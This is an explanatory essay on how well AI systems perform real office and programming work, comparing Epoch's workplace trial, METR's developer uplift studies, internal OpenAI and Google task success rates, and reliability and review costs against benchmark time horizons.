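Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task also lowered the scores. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it and every task counted equally, its average over 12 tasks would have been about 68%. If a workplace trial drops every task AI has learned to do, AI will keep appearing unable to do the job, even as less of the job is left for people.

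Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample of office work, and other employers may accept work that Epoch would reject. The trial's strength is that the people who set the standard apply it in their own jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a smaller trial in February 2026, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his own tasks and AI failed all of them. One task was to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the agent handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could complete the whole transfer by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

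### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Epoch tested models working alone, but most people use AI as a tool. METR has run randomized studies to measure how much time this saves them. In the first study, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

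The best models of that time had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks. METR's horizons compare models with newcomers to a project, and these developers knew their projects well, so an hour-long horizon didn't imply that the models would save them time. The developers' mistaken impression is a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate how much AI helps them.

In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results:

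| Study | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the study would have made them do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would otherwise take 20.

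Leaving out a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 10% less with AI, plus two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the study will find a saving of 10%.

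Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. METR concluded that AI had probably helped more than its numbers showed, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". A speedup is plausible, but both new confidence intervals include zero effect.

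Measuring time also leaves out whether the work was worth doing. An agent may take ten minutes to build a tool that would have taken a developer a day, but that speed is of little value if nobody needed the tool. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a May survey, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. Another METR project, described in its list of research notes, used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain.

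### A fixed task for everyone

In November 2026 METR piloted a design in which nobody had to give up AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (code for further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

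Because everyone did the same task, developers couldn't hold back the tasks that AI would do best. However, the 1.8 figure is one model's advantage over another, so it can't be compared with the 2025 result, which compared using AI with not using it. The pilot also covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

Speeding up one kind of task speeds up the whole job by less. If AI makes a researcher 1.8 times as fast at tasks that take up 40% of the week, and the rest stays the same, the week's work will take 0.6 + 0.4/1.8 = 0.82 times as long, an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.7 times.

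### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Programming benchmarks usually count a task as done if the code passes automated tests. In 2025, METR checked what such tests miss by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The code passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to add to the projects. Common faults included missing documentation, too few tests for the new code, and poor code quality.

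METR estimated that AI-written code that passed automatic scoring would need another 20–30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the entire task. Automatic scoring would count that code as a complete success and a strict manager as a failure, but a developer willing to fix it might save some time.

The study was small and the model is now old, but METR found the same kind of gap on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark. In March 2026 it reported that many AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests would not be good enough for the projects to accept.

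### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

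OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at where coding agents still performed unevenly. When researchers delegate tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents now finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Scores on METR's tests would have predicted a much higher figure. That month, METR found that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. If success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, such a model should complete about 89% of three-hour tasks.

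Naam compares benchmarks with company work at a stricter success rate, 80%. For the models that OpenAI and Google measured, Naam estimates time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the index's relationship to METR's results. These estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed.

Naam also compares the internal horizons with the same kind of estimate for the best model available on 1 September, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam concludes that real research is far messier than the benchmarks and that forecasts based on them are badly misleading.

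### How large the gap is

Critics have objected that the index may be a poor basis for Naam's comparison. Converting an index score into hours adds an uncertain step, but METR's measurements give a similar result. If a model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success implies an 80% horizon of about 7.3 hours, roughly 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the conversion is unlikely to explain the factor of 33. The factor of 133 is more doubtful, because it relies on an 80% horizon more than three times as long as this one.

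Comparing results at 80% success makes the gap look larger. METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, has described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought", because the fitted curve has too few constants to match short and long tasks separately. A curve through OpenAI's two figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, reaches 50% at a little over two hours. METR's 50% horizon, a working week, is nearly 20 times as long, so the gap is still large.

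Impossible tasks could account for more of it. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete, such as fixing a program when the fault is in another system. Test builders try to remove such tasks. The table estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon on feasible tasks alone, assuming that a given share of the delegated tasks at every length is impossible.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on feasible tasks | Gap, if 33 times originally |
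|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 minutes | 33 times |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 13 times |
| 15% | 49 minutes | 8 times |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% on the full set, so the 80% horizon would not measure its ability. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, correcting for them would raise it only from a little over two hours to three. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's factor of 33, but not the whole difference between company work and METR's suite.

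Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and may give agents only those they expect to succeed, which would make the success rate too high. They may also try harder tasks as the agents improve, so a better agent could have the same success rate as a worse one. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, which could explain part of the slow growth that Naam found. To measure progress properly, a company could give its old and new models the same sample of past requests.

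Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. METR found faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of Epoch's standard, so a lead large enough to close the gap would have to come from models that Anthropic hasn't released, or from better ways of using them.

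### Missing context and unclear goals

Test builders have to supply everything a task requires, or nobody could complete it. Brand and Burnham note that reviewers checked that the Remote Labor Index's projects had complete instructions and materials. At work, finding missing information is often part of the task. A programmer who has maintained a payment system for years may know that one large customer depends on an odd feature that looks like a mistake. A model given only the code and a request to tidy it up might remove the feature and still pass every test.

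Epoch's trial gave models the context a new employee would have, which is more realistic than a single prompt. But a new employee keeps learning, and by the third month knows which charts the editor dislikes and who can answer a question about last year's data. The models lacked that knowledge and couldn't ask anyone for it.

Many jobs also include deciding what counts as a good result. "Make this script faster" has an obvious measure of success, whereas "find out why customers are leaving" could require interviews, a statistical analysis or a decision that the question is too broad. GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment in the Epoch trial shows that a model can complete the steps of such a task without achieving its purpose. The judgement tasks in METR's November update provide similar evidence, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

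### Reliability and the cost of checking

An employer can't tell from an average success rate whether a model will succeed every time it gets the same kind of request. Mercor (2026) ran models four times on each task in a revised version of APEX-Agents, its test of banking, consulting and legal work. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs, more than any other model. Some models with similar scores solved more tasks at least once but were less consistent. On some tasks, a model found the right information and made sense of confusing messages in one run but never looked for the figures it needed in another.

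How reliable a model has to be depends largely on how long its work takes to check. By the formula OpenAI used for GDPval, trying the model first saves time only if

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

where *w* is the share of results that are good enough, and *M*, *R* and *H* are the times for the model's work, the review and doing the task by hand. With GPT-5's times on GDPval, a success rate above 28% was enough.

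If checking a legal argument takes 90% as long as writing one, the model has to succeed more than 90% of the time to save the lawyer time. This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. When mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the model needs a higher success rate, and METR's Kwa suggests that some tasks need 98% or more before they are worth automating.

Having a second AI check the work helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges have the same limitations as the AI workers they grade, and gave the malformed 3D bathroom from the Remote Labor Index as an example.

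The human share of the work can also shrink more slowly than scores rise. Kwa points out that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. Someone who used to spend five minutes on each of ten failures might now spend ten minutes on each of five, which saves no time.

### What can be graded can also be trained on

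Companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. Kwa concludes that an automatically graded test will overstate real-world ability unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones companies train on, and such tasks are hard to build. This training may give models real skills, as the best models show in mathematics and programming, but it gives them more practice at the kinds of tasks that appear in tests than at the rest of a job.

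Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. If they are right, scores on verifiable tasks could keep rising and we could still not know how soon companies will be able to use AI for the rest of their work.

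Epoch's results broadly fit this view. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is long and complicated, but it always shows whether the player has won. On Epoch's own tasks, the same generation of models did worst when the goal required judgement. Verifiability doesn't fully explain the results, though. At the game's hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

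### When tests understate what AI can do

During 2026, engineers used AI to complete software projects much larger than any in METR's suite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work using about $120,000 worth of AI, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

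One person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 50 times a 40-hour time horizon, and the GitHub estimate is for a whole team. The engineer who led the project made that estimate, and METR's 2025 study showed that developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. But those developers were off by tens of percentage points, and an error that size would still leave a very large saving.

These projects don't show that METR's horizons are wrong, because METR tests a model on a whole task without help, whereas an engineer can divide a rewrite into thousands of smaller pieces, run many agents at once and step in when they get stuck. A rewrite also suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two automatically. A time horizon can therefore greatly understate the size of project people can finish with AI when the work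 is easy to divide and check.

Epoch's rule of one attempt without help probably also made models look less useful than they would be in an office. If a colleague had asked GPT-6 Astra why 22% of its runs were empty, it might have found the low output limit and repeated the experiment. A supervisor who spends five minutes on such a question could save much of a day's work.

Poorly written tasks can also hide a model's ability. Mercor found that scores rose overall when it specified the APEX-Agents tasks more clearly, so some of the earlier failures came from unclear instructions. Clearer instructions make a fairer test of whether a model can do a defined piece of work, but they also remove some of the confusion that office workers deal with every day.
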